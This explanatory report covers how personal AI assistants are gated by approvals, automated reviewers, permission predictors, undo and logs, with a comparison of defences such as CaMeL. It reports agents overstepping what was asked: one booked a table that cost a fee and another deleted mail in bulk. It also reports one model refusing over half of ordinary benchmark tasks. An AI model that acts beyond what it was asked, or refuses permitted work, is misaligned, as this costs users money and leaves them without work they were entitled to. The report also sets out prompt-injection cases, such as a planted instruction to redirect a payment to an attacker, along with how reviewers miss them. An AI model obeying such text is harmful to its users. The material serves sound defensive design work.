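Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 36 people worked with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden defect but passed the available checks, and sometimes had a defect that made a check fail. People readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the hidden defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of it.

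A calendar program can show failures of this kind when it checks for clashes or compares the proposed date with the one in the clinic's email. A red "overlaps school pickup" line gives the person a specific reason to stop. But people may take the absence of red lines as proof that nothing is wrong, as they did with the absence of highlights in SemanticCommit.

### Editing, grouping and timing

Before-and-after views have an advantage over descriptions because they show which values would change. SemanticCommit and Canvas both offer one, so the comparison between them doesn't measure its value. The evidence on editing is also indirect. Someone who rewrites an assistant's draft reply, as Nordström does, has to read at least part of it, whereas a person can press "approve" without looking. But a person may edit one field without checking the others. They might change a new appointment from 14:00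 to 15:00 without noticing that it is their daughter's.

Edits are still useful as a record. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a format that stores each correction as the difference between the proposed and corrected versions, with the person's reason. If somebody keeps changing "delete" to "postpone" for overdue tasks, the program can suggest postponing them in future.

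Grouping reduces the number of prompts but can hide details. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step. "Clear 12 overdue tasks" is such a plan. A table with a row for each task, like Pimcore's, keeps the details visible. It can list the riskiest tasks first, so that a person who tires halfway down has already read them.

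The timing of a question also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models the time people spend confirming an agent's work, finding and correcting an error, and having the agent redo the later steps. Its method places checks where they should save the most time overall. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks. For the overdue tasks, a useful checkpoint comes after the assistant has decided which tasks to delete and which to postpone, but before it writes emails about any of them. The study compared intermediate checks only with a check at the end and mainly measured time, so it does not show whether intermediate checks help people refuse unrequested actions.

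Other suggestions are plausible but have less evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using colour to show how easily the person can undo an action, letting them modify it, and stating clearly what happens if nobody answers; it says the agent should wait. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes deliberate friction to keep people engaged and monitoring that flags low-quality approvals. For example, GitHub can add friction through Claude by making a person type a repository's name before deleting it. If every approval required typing, people would probably soon do that automatically too.

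### Testing one's own review

Someone who has approved hundreds of proposals can't easily tell whether they are reviewing well, because they don't know which mistakes they missed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long people take to approve, how often they edit or refuse, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also suggests planting proposals that are harmless but clearly wrong, and blocking them before they take effect. For example, a calendar program could occasionally propose moving the team review to three in the morning. If the person approved, the program would leave the event alone and tell them what they missed.

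Planting errors among the proposals measures how many bad ones a person catches, which an approval rate can't. Planted errors also take up attention and could annoy the user, and an absurd error is easier to spot than a receipt for the wrong quarter. A better test would copy the assistant's real mistakes, such as a wrong event with the right title or a task that only looks finished. If the person approves most of these, the approval step gives them little protection, and the program should block more of those actions or make them easy to undo.

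## Changes that run without approval, and how to undo them

Approving every change takes the person's time and catches only some mistakes, so most assistants make some changes without asking. A good design allows this only where a mistake would do little harm, and it lets the person undo it.

### Which properties of a change matter

Whether a change should run without approval depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse it, whether it affects other people, how many records it touches, how sensitive those records are, and whether the person asked for it.

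*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the first two into a scale of harm and uses it to measure how much unneeded access a safeguard leaves open. Each level has three times the weight of the one before it.

| Action | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible read or draft in one's own records | 1 | Save a draft reply |
| Reversible action that touches somebody else | 3 | Share a task list with a colleague |
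| Irreversible action in one's own records | 9 | Permanently delete a task |
| Irreversible action that touches somebody else or money | 27 | Email the clinic |

Moving a user's own dentist event comes closest to the first row, though it isn't quite a read or a draft. Moving the team review with the same tool comes closer to the last row, because it sends guests notices that nobody can recall.

The size of a change matters because one misreading can spoil every item in a batch. Sensitivity matters even in a small change, because one line about a medical appointment can do more harm than fifty shopping lists if the wrong person sees it.

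Whether the person asked for a change affects how likely it is to be wrong, but a request can sound broader than the person meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the company's programming assistant. The reviewer treats whatever the assistant chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a program) therefore doesn't permit the assistant to delete a batch of them. By the same reasoning, "clear out the overdue tasks" wouldn't permit deleting all 12.

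Claude Duet, an Anthropic assistant that works in the background on a person's connected accounts, asks before sending potentially sensitive messages or deleting information, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). It needs approval every time it makes a payment or creates an account. It is not allowed to trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter somebody else's account, even if the person agrees.

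### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule can help a designer choose between asking for approval and acting without it. Let p be the chance that a change is wrong, d the chance that the person catches the mistake when asked, L the loss if the wrong change stands, and c the burden of asking. L and c are both measured in seconds of the person's time.

If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability that a change is wrong and L is the loss from a wrong change. Asking adds a loss c each time for the interruption, and the person catches a mistake with probability d, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is better when p × d × L is greater than c.

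Suppose that 2% of changes are wrong (p = 0.02), the person catches 60% of the wrong ones (d = 0.6), and a question takes 8 seconds:

- A wrong change that costs 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, gives 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,800 = 21.6 seconds. That is more than 8, so the assistant should ask.
- A wrong change that costs 2 minutes gives 0.02 × 0.6 × 120 = 1.4 seconds, so it should not ask.

With these illustrative inputs, the break-even point is a loss of about 11 minutes. The values of c and d are close to what Yan measured for the group that approved every action, which took about 8 seconds per prompt and blocked about 60% of overreach. Nobody has measured c and d for a person's own calendar over several months.

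The value of d also falls as prompts multiply. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company paid 1,053 testers to do programming work with an assistant. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Commands are harder to read than "Delete Team review", and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so people may do better with their own calendars. With p and c unchanged, a lower d moves the break-even point a long way:

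| Chance that the person catches the mistake | Loss above which a question is worth asking |
|---|---|
| 60% | 11 minutes |
| 17% | 39 minutes |
| 5% | 2 hours 13 minutes |

The last row means that a tired person's approval is no longer worth the time it takes, not that a two-hour loss is acceptable. The designer should therefore block the change, hand it to an automated reviewer or make it easy to reverse.

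The rule also treats each question separately, although each one may make the person less careful with the next. It leaves out the delay while a question waits for an answer, and the good changes that people refuse by mistake. It measures loss only in the person's time, which is a poor measure of a leaked diagnosis or of an hour that four colleagues lose. An average can make a rare disaster look minor, so a designer might have the assistant always ask when the possible loss is above some level, however small p is.

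Undo makes L smaller. Suppose the person notices 70% of the wrong changes in time and needs a minute to reverse each one. The average loss then falls from 30 minutes to 0.3 × 1,800 + 0.7 × 60 = 582 seconds. Multiplying by p and d gives 7.0 seconds, just under the time lost by asking. A good undo button can therefore replace a question, but only for mistakes that people notice.

For the records in the running example, the rule and the five properties suggest defaults like these:

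| Change | Main consideration | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Tick off "buy milk" when the person says it is done | Requested, easy to reverse | Run |
| Give 12 overdue tasks new dates | Many items, but the program can restore all the old dates together | Run and report |
| Delete 12 overdue tasks | One may be the only reminder of a bill | Ask, with a row for each task |
| Move the dentist event | A wrong time could mean a missed appointment | Ask |
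| Move the team review | Four other people | Ask |
| Send bank details to a stranger | Sensitive, and nobody can take it back | Never |

A designer can't write a row for every possible change. Developers have tried fixed rules, automated reviewers and programs that predict the person's answer.

### Fixed rules by consequence

A rule such as "ask before anything that spends money" works only if the program can identify which tools spend money, which may not be clear from their names. Yan built a proxy in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, then labels the tool by type of action, sensitivity of the data and whether it affects anything outside the person's own environment. The proxy applies the person's rules to these labels. If several rules match, it follows the strictest. If none match or the model reports low confidence, it asks the person.

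Three people independently labelled 120 tools, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and Yan compared the model's labels with theirs. A simulated "never" rule for each type of action missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the person reduced the share of missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary stops and prompts to 7%. The improvement was small because the model was usually confident when it was wrong.

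The labels also varied between runs. Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It also hasn't been tested on tools with misleading descriptions. The developer of a personal assistant connected to a calendar, a mailbox and a task list could avoid most of these errors by checking the labels by hand and storing them.

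Even a correct label has the same weakness as a tool list, because it describes the tool and not the particular call. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an assistant has to raise the rent in scheduled payment 7, but the landlord's notice contains a planted instruction to use the same tool to redirect payment 6 to an attacker.

A test of how much this matters used 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and chat tasks, along with thousands of generated calls that the tasks did not need. It measured the share of these unneeded calls that each safeguard would allow, weighted by the harm scale above. A list of exactly the right tools for each task, with no limits on their inputs, let through 36%. A list that also fixed the inputs let through 0.2%. Nobody could write the second list in advance for real requests, but ordinary code can check some inputs, such as the number of guests, the number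 of items or a recipient's address.

The rules people write for themselves tend to be broad. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer judges each call as it comes, so it can take the request and the inputs into account. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps too, which makes official what Michael and Roesner had suspected when Claude saved a draft unasked. In Claude Code it works roughly as follows:

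1. Tools that only read run at once. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers keep earlier versions of those files.
2. Every other call goes to a reviewing model, which sees the person's messages and the assistant's calls. It doesn't see the assistant's explanations or the results of earlier calls, so neither a persuasive assistant nor text planted in a web page can argue with it.
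3. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the call, it considers the call again and reasons at length.
4. If it blocks the call, the assistant receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the person.

In the second step, the reviewer, like a proxy, sees only an identifier in a calendar deletion call and can't tell which event it belongs to. The host could add the event's title, but a stranger may have written it, so the reviewer would be reading untrusted text. It would be safer to add facts that ordinary code can work out, such as the number of guests and whether the event matches the date in the request.

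Tests of the reviewer have given very different results. Anthropic tested it on its own employees' real sessions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was not.

| Test | Wrong actions let through | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real overreaching actions and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
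| Anthropic: the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: all 253 changes | 81.0% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: the 160 changes that reached the reviewer | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues: calls that the task did not need, weighted by harm | 30% | 1% to 3% |

Two things explain most of the bad result in the third row. First, 36.8% of the changes never reached the reviewer, because the assistant made them by editing project files. A personal assistant would have the same gap if its developer exempted the task list from review because tasks are easy to restore. Second, the requests were deliberately vague. Of the 160 changes it judged, the reviewer blocked about 30% of the wrong ones and 32% of the good ones, so a block gave the user no information about whether the action was wrong.

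Under the ask-or-act rule, the reviewer's usefulness depends heavily on which of these tests a person's requests resemble. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are wrong. At the error rates in the first row, the reviewer flags about 17 wrong changes and 4 good ones. A flagged change then has an 81% chance of being wrong, so the assistant should ask even if a mistake would lose the person only 2 minutes. An unflagged change has a 0.35% chance of being wrong, so the assistant can act without asking even if a mistake would lose 30 minutes. At the error rates in the fourth row, a flagged change is no more likely to be wrong than any other, so the flags don't help the assistant decide whether to ask. A request like "Move the dentist to Friday at 14:00" resembles the first test, while "clear out the overdue tasks" resembles the fourth.

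In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, the user had approved a similar action earlier, or had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning the step that would overwrite its history.

Ji and colleagues published their results in April 2026. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, a safety company, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Sharma and colleagues' test is from September. The 30% in that test overstates the problem in one respect, because it counts calls that an assistant might never propose. But repeated runs on identical input agreed on only about 95% of the verdicts, so the reviewer may block a call once and allow the same call later.

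Automated review may still be better than review by a tired person. In Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused only six. But Anthropic sells the product, and it ran the comparison on programming commands, where a model's knowledge matters more than it would with a family calendar. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

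### Predicting what the person would allow

A program can also try to predict whether the person would approve a request. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people whether an assistant could share particular data with particular tools. Their predictor gives a language model some facts about the person, the person's earlier decisions and the likely decisions of people with similar records. It matched people's answers 85.1% of the time, but it granted 15.2% of the requests that people would have refused.

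The system's accuracy rose to 94.4% when it decided only the 25.9% of requests it was surest about and left the rest to the person. Accuracy also varied by tool, from 76.4% for text messages to 92.0% for calendars. The system was right 66.9% of the time with no record of a person's decisions, and 77.7% of the time with the person's answers to between one and four questions. All of these decisions concern sharing data. Someone who lets an assistant share their calendar may still not want it to delete events, so a designer can't assume that the 92.0% accuracy for calendars also applies to changes.

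Sharma and colleagues tested the same predictor on their office and banking tasks. It left 8% of the harm-weighted excess open, or 2% when it had a history of earlier decisions. But they built that history from the correct answers to other tasks, whereas a real history would include careless approvals. The predictor also lowered the share of tasks an assistant completed by 11.3 percentage points, while auto mode lowered it by 3.4.

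*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* presents PATH, a model in which each permission depends on its parents, as deleting events depends on seeing them. PATH estimates the chance that a person grants a permission given that they have granted its parents, and multiplies this by the parents' probabilities. If a person has a 90% chance of letting the assistant see events, and a 50% chance of then letting it delete them, the chance that they allow deletion is 45%. PATH therefore never rates a permission as more likely than its parent, so it never lets the assistant delete events it can't see.

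PATH's answers are consistent but not necessarily right. On Wu and colleagues' data, it scored an AUC of 0.677. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a permission the person would grant above one they would not, and guessing scores 0.5. PATH is therefore too weak to grant permissions on its own, but it could draft a list of settings for the person to correct.

### Keeping and restoring earlier versions

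Whichever method lets a change through, some of these changes will be wrong. Undo depends on what the service kept:

- **Version history** keeps the earlier values of a record, so that the program can put the dentist event back to Thursday at 10:00.
- **Soft deletion** hides a record without destroying it, as WebCalendar does. It keeps the event's identifier, guest list and replies, which the person would lose if the program had to create the event again.
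- **An undo window** limits how long either lasts, or delays an action so that the person can cancel it before it takes effect.

The undo window has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025. Half of them took 70 days or more to come to light. These were security incidents, and people should notice a misplaced meeting sooner. But if an assistant deletes an electricity bill by mistake, a trash folder that empties after 30 days may no longer have it when the reminder letter arrives.

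Restoring a whole calendar to an earlier state is rarely what the person wants, because good changes have followed the bad one:

| Step | Who | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant | Moves the dentist event from Thursday to Friday |
| 2 | Assistant | Gives the overdue tasks new dates |
| 3 | Person | Adds the clinic's phone number to the dentist event |
| 4 | Person | Moves the team review to Wednesday |

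If the person returns everything to its state before step 1, they lose the phone number and the review's new time. *Cassette-Editor* (Zeng and Zhong, 2026) solves the same problem for video editing, where a person and an assistant work on one project. Every accepted change by either one becomes a step in a shared history. To reverse an early step and keep the later ones, the assistant reads the project as it was before that step and writes the old value as a new change. In the calendar, step 5 would set the dentist event's time back to Thursday and leave the phone number alone. An edit made after an ordinary undo starts a separate branch, so the undone steps remain available.

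The full system succeeded in all three attempts at each of four requests of this kind, while a version with simpler tools succeeded in a quarter of its attempts. That version kept the shared history but lacked several other aids, so an assistant needs more than the history to use it well. A calendar program can do this with ordinary code instead of a model. The code compares the event's current time with the time the assistant wrote. If they match, it restores the old time. If the person has changed the time since, it asks them what to do.

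### Stopping an assistant that is still working

Undo doesn't help much while the assistant is still making changes. Zeng and Zhong's editor refuses the person's edits and undo requests until the assistant's run ends or pauses. This prevents clashes in a video project, but in a mailbox it would have kept Summer Yue from either rescuing her emails or halting the deletions.

A personal assistant therefore needs a stop control that comes before everything else, works from any of the person's devices and doesn't pass through the model. The most dependable place for the control is the program or service that carries out the changes. When the person presses stop, it would:

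1. refuse every further call from the assistant;
2. cancel changes that are waiting to run;
3. mark any call whose outcome is unknown, so that somebody checks it;
4. return control of the records to the person and list what the assistant changed, with an undo button beside each item.

Anthropic's Claude Ship reviews changes to program code and can approve some of them without a person. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, one of its agents comments after every change, describing what it did and how to undo it, and team members can tell the agent to stop. The team writes a policy file that sets which changes need a person. Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode before relying on Claude's approvals.

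The same trial would suit a personal assistant. For a few weeks, the program could record which changes it would have made unasked while the person still decides each one. The share that the person refuses or corrects estimates p for each kind of change. Later, if the person undoes several changes of one kind, the program can go back to asking about that kind.

### Logs that the assistant does not write

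To undo or stop a change, the person has to know what happened. The assistant's summary is a poor source, so the service that made the change should write the log somewhere the assistant can't edit it. Each entry should record the time, the call, the old and new values, and whether a person, a standing rule or an automated reviewer allowed the change.

Companies that use agents often lack records of what the agents did. Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, describes an exercise in which executives worked through a crisis at an invented company whose audit trails were not detailed enough to show what an agent had done.

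A service also has to distinguish the assistant's changes from the person's. Google's separate client IDs for agents make this possible for calls through its APIs. If the assistant works through the person's logged-in browser, the service may record its changes as the person's own. The assistant's program then has to keep the log, which is less trustworthy if the assistant can write to the computer that stores it.

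### What no undo reaches

Restoring a record does not reverse what other people have already seen or done.

| Change | What undo restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the team review | The old time | The guests received a notice, may have rearranged their day, and may now get a second notice |
| Invited the wrong person | The guest list | That person may have read the title and the names of the other guests |
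| Cancelled the dentist by email | Only the calendar entry | The clinic may have given the slot to somebody else |
| Booked a table | Nothing, if the restaurant charges for cancelling | The fee |
| Deleted the electricity bill task | The task | A late fee, if the due date has passed |
| Connected an app | No new access after disconnecting | Whatever the assistant's memory has kept |

Vogel cites a report that the investor Jason Yeh asked the assistant Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. According to Help Net Security, Claude Duet, like Instinct, can keep information from a disconnected app until the user resets the assistant's memory.

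Some changes, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the person needs protection before they take effect. The program can hold an outgoing email for ten minutes, keep notices off by default, or ask the person first. A delay takes less of their attention than a question, but it works only if they happen to look during those ten minutes.

### Who answers for a change

The restaurant or clinic dealt with the person's name and account, so it will usually seek payment from the person first, whether or not they approved the change. Yeh's fee is an example. It is harder to say whether the person can recover the loss from the company that made the assistant.

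The law on this is new. Vogel reports that California no longer lets companies escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This removes one defence but does not decide who pays in a particular case. US senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. In EqualAI's exercise, the contracts with suppliers did not specify who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Vogel wants companies to decide in advance who investigates an unauthorized action, who can halt the assistant and how users get their money back.

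Approving a change weakens a person's complaint about it, but how much should depend on what the screen showed. Someone who approved "Move Team review, four guests will receive an email" can hardly blame the developer for the emails. Someone who approved "Update event d81f" has a better case, because they couldn't judge the change from what they saw. People in Yan's study had approved most of the overreach that ran, so a company that treated every click as full consent would shift most of the blame onto its users.

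When a change runs without approval, responsibility for a mistake depends on what allowed the change. If the person set a rule that lets the assistant delete routine tasks, they accepted some risk of losing one. If an automated reviewer allowed the deletion, the developer chose that reviewer and accepted its error rate, and the person may not know the reviewer exists. Either argument requires a log that records whether the rule or the reviewer allowed the change.

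## How much usefulness each level of access gives up

Giving an assistant less access leaves fewer mistakes to trace and undo but more work for the person. Monday's request is a useful test of how much more work, because it combines a calendar change, a message to an outsider and a batch of small edits.

### One request under four designs

Suppose again that the clinic has emailed an offer to move the dentist appointment to Friday at 14:00 and will hold the slot until noon on Wednesday. The request, "Move the dentist so it stops clashing with the review, and clear out the overdue tasks," needs 14 changes: a reply accepting the offer, a new time for the calendar event, and a change to each of the 12 tasks. In all four designs, the same model mistakes last quarter's receipt for proof that the person has paid the electricity bill.

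| Design | What the assistant does on Monday | What the person decides | What waits overnight | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Finds the overlap, the clinic's offer and the free slot, and suggests what to do with each task | All 14 changes, and makes each by hand | Whatever the person hasn't got round to | The person forgets to reply and loses the slot |
| Propose everything | Also drafts the reply and stores the calendar change and 12 task changes as proposals | All 14 changes, with a click for each | Everything, until the person reviews it | The person approves "electricity bill: done" without checking the receipt |
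| Write, with approval for outside or irreversible steps | Ticks off or postpones the tasks, and drafts the reply | Whether to send the reply | The reply and the calendar change | The assistant ticks off the electricity bill, and the person doesn't notice |
| Full write | Sends the reply and deletes the tasks | Nothing | The calendar change, until the clinic confirms | The assistant deletes the bill, or accepts a slot that clashes with an event in an app it can't read |

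Under the defaults suggested earlier, the assistant would also ask before moving the dentist event. But the clinic's confirmation gives the time, so ordinary code can compare it with the event's time and move the event without asking.

Most of the saving comes from letting the assistant change tasks without asking, which cuts the person's decisions from 14 to one. People took 33 seconds per decision with Hossain and colleagues' most informative screen, so at that rate the change saves about seven minutes. Full write access removes the last decision too, but that decision covers the only message that can't be taken back.

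With the electricity bill, those seven minutes give the person a chance to catch the wrong receipt, which they get only by handling each task themselves. A rule about outside and irreversible steps doesn't stop a program from ticking off the task, because that is reversible. The program could catch such cases by asking about any task that mentions a payment, which would add one or two decisions.

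Full write access works better than the other designs when there is a deadline. With each of the others, the person loses the Friday slot if they don't look at the assistant's work before noon on Wednesday.

### The email and calendar assistant in *Design Patterns*

Some designs take more time and also make certain requests impossible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) works through ten applications, including an assistant that reads and changes a person's mail and calendar. In this case, the attacker can send the person emails and invitations, and wants to extract private data, send mail in the person's name or hide messages from them. The paper's guiding principle is that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

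| Pattern | How it works | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| User confirmation | The person approves every email, invitation, move and deletion | Mail to the wrong recipient or with visibly altered text | Data hidden in invisible characters |
| Plan-then-execute | The assistant fixes its steps, as a list or a program, before it reads any mail | Steps that a planted instruction tries to add, such as a deletion | Altered text or recipients within the planned steps |
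| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the mail, and the model with tools handles the result as a sealed variable | Planted text reaching the model that can act | A tampered draft, which the assistant may send unseen |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against skipping confirmation for mail sent within a company. Confirming only external mail would stop data from leaving the company, but an attacker could still have the assistant ask a co-worker to ignore a security alert. Google's rules of November 2026 reportedly require approval only for external mail, which would leave this gap open.

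They expect the two patterns that restrict the model to reduce this assistant's usefulness only slightly, because strangers' messages should seldom determine which actions it takes. The plan still has to be flexible. In their example, the user asks the assistant to "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", and the assistant doesn't know at the start how many emails it will send or to whom. The plan has to include a loop that finds the people the user meets or writes to most and sends each of them the notice. An attacker who sent enough invitations might get onto that list.

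A fixed plan cannot handle a request in which the message determines the action, such as "Do what the school's email asks." It can also fail on Monday's request if the clinic's email says to confirm through an online form and the plan provides only for a reply. The person would then have to read the email and make a new request that mentions the form.

### What strict designs cost in completed tasks

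CaMeL, a system introduced in 2025, puts the program version of this idea into practice:

1. A model that sees only the person's request and the tool descriptions writes a program.
2. The program calls the tools and keeps their results in variables, which that model never reads.
3. When the program needs something from a text, such as the time the clinic offers, a second model without tools extracts it.
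4. Ordinary code tracks where each value came from and can block a call that breaks a rule.

In October 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues) measured the loss of usefulness on the 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. The tools were divided among specialised agents that each ran CaMeL. The figures below are for runs without any attack.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Points lost |
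|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, on the 45 tasks it did not refuse | 91.1% | 84.4% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 14.4 |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. A stricter version, which also keeps one agent's findings from becoming another agent's instructions, lowered GPT-5.5's rate further, to 66.0%, but did not change Claude Fable 5's.

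Most of the failures occurred because the program had fixed its steps before seeing any data, and the need for another step appeared only later. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued anyway. In the same way, a calendar program could request Friday's free slots, receive the following Friday's, and book one.

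CaMeL completed fewer tasks in other tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it completed 29 of 97 tasks (30%), while two less strict systems, SecureClaw and Progent, completed 59 each. Of 629 attacks, none succeeded against CaMeL, 4 succeeded against SecureClaw and 24 against Progent. Part of the gap between CaMeL's 30% here and the 73% in the table may come from the setup. Peters-Gill and colleagues added a description of what each tool returns, because a program has to handle results that its author hasn't seen.

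CaMeL does worst on open-ended tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an assistant to change its plan partway through. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require this, for instance because a website emails a login code. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four main models tested, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3%. The design of the tasks nearly guarantees CaMeL's failure, since each one needs a step that the request doesn't reveal. The assistants were also told not to ask the user for confirmation, so the test shows what strict designs lose when nobody is available to answer.

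Planning in stages recovers much of the loss. The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) enforces its limits in code but lets the model write a new plan after seeing the results of the last one. It completed only slightly fewer tasks than an assistant without protection. Some of its errors still came from plans written too early. In one task, the plan used the second model to find the most recent email about resetting a password. That model picked one from an unsafe address, and the plan used it without checking it.

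### Counting approvals as well as tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that researchers are unfair to strict designs because they usually compare a strict assistant that gets no human help with an unprotected one that acts freely. In practice, a careful developer would make the unprotected assistant ask before every consequential step, so the comparison should include the person's approvals.

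Prudentia is a form of information flow control that keeps text labelled as untrusted hidden in variables. The session becomes untrusted only if the model opens one of these variables, and later consequential calls then generally need approval. Prudentia tells the model these rules, so the model can avoid opening mail unnecessarily. The model can also ask the person to vouch for an email before opening it. Vouching once for an email that lists ten things to do replaces ten approvals.

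The table gives results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo. Fides is the earlier system on which Prudentia builds, and its model doesn't know the rules.

| Design | Completed with no approvals | With at most one per task | With no limit | Approvals in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7 |

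The 35.1% is roughly what the assistant would complete with read access alone, and about half of what it completes with approvals. Prudentia completes as many tasks without any approvals as the ordinary assistant does with 52 approvals. But Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person approves every step in a successful run, and they point out that their labels can replace approval only as a defence against attacks. The labels don't detect when a model has misread a request. If the person vouches for the clinic's email, the assistant can accept the offer and move the event without asking for approval, even if it has picked the daughter's appointment by mistake.

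### Three views of how much an assistant should do alone

In May 2026, Google launched Gemini Spark, an assistant that keeps working in the background. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* presents it as a way to hand over time-consuming chores, including while the user is asleep. In one sample request, Spark finds local events during a trip to Bali and adds them to the user's calendar on free days. In another, it copies the details of every new booking email into a spreadsheet. Waiting for approval each time would defeat the purpose of both requests.

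Google says that Spark is designed to ask before "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails", which puts it closer to the design with approval for outside steps than to full write. The boundary is not entirely clear, though, because Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* suggests using it to archive newsletters and unsubscribe from mailing lists, and unsubscribing has an effect outside the mailbox. Android Authority's *Google’s upcoming 'Gemini Spark' could soon book your flights* (2026) also reports that a pre-launch screen warned that Spark could share sensitive information or make purchases without asking in some situations.

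Google also sells a more cautious product, AI Inbox, which it introduced in Gmail in January 2026 (TechRadar, *Google is making your AI inbox even smarter*, 2026). At the event where it announced Spark, Google upgraded AI Inbox to draft replies for the user to review. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk*, reports that Google has since let people give Spark tasks and manage Gmail by voice, and that 63% of Gemini users talk to it aloud. Reviewing is harder when the user is speaking instead of reading, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned. For example, a table of 12 overdue tasks is easy to scan on a screen but tedious to listen to.

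Developers who prefer suggestions worry more about ordinary mistakes. Nordström, who built his own mail assistant, argued that people who hand over control become inattentive monitors. Jean-Denis Greze, whose company Town sells an assistant for mail and calendars, says in Platformer's *Town's CEO on the self-organizing company* that customers are least happy about what he calls "egg on face" errors, such as a meeting time that is an hour off because the assistant got daylight saving wrong. In another case, the assistant researched a different person with the same name before a customer's meeting, and the customer stopped trusting its notes.

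To avoid such errors, Town's assistant asks before acting if it is unsure. This rule can miss errors, because a model that has mixed up two people with the same name may be quite sure it has the right one. Town has stricter rules against attacks, because an outsider's email could contain instructions to leak private data. The assistant has no tool for sending email to outsiders, so it drafts the message and the person sends it. It also asks for approval before any chain of actions that would take information outside Town.

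Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant is unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while it and its defences both depend on current language models. They would rather build assistants that do less but can't do certain kinds of harm, even when the model fails. Attackers keep trying until something works, which is a strong argument for such limits. The limits do little about Greze's errors, though, since a fixed plan can still book the wrong hour. A personal assistant needs code to limit what attackers can do and some form of review for ordinary mistakes.

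### Whether better models remove the trade-off

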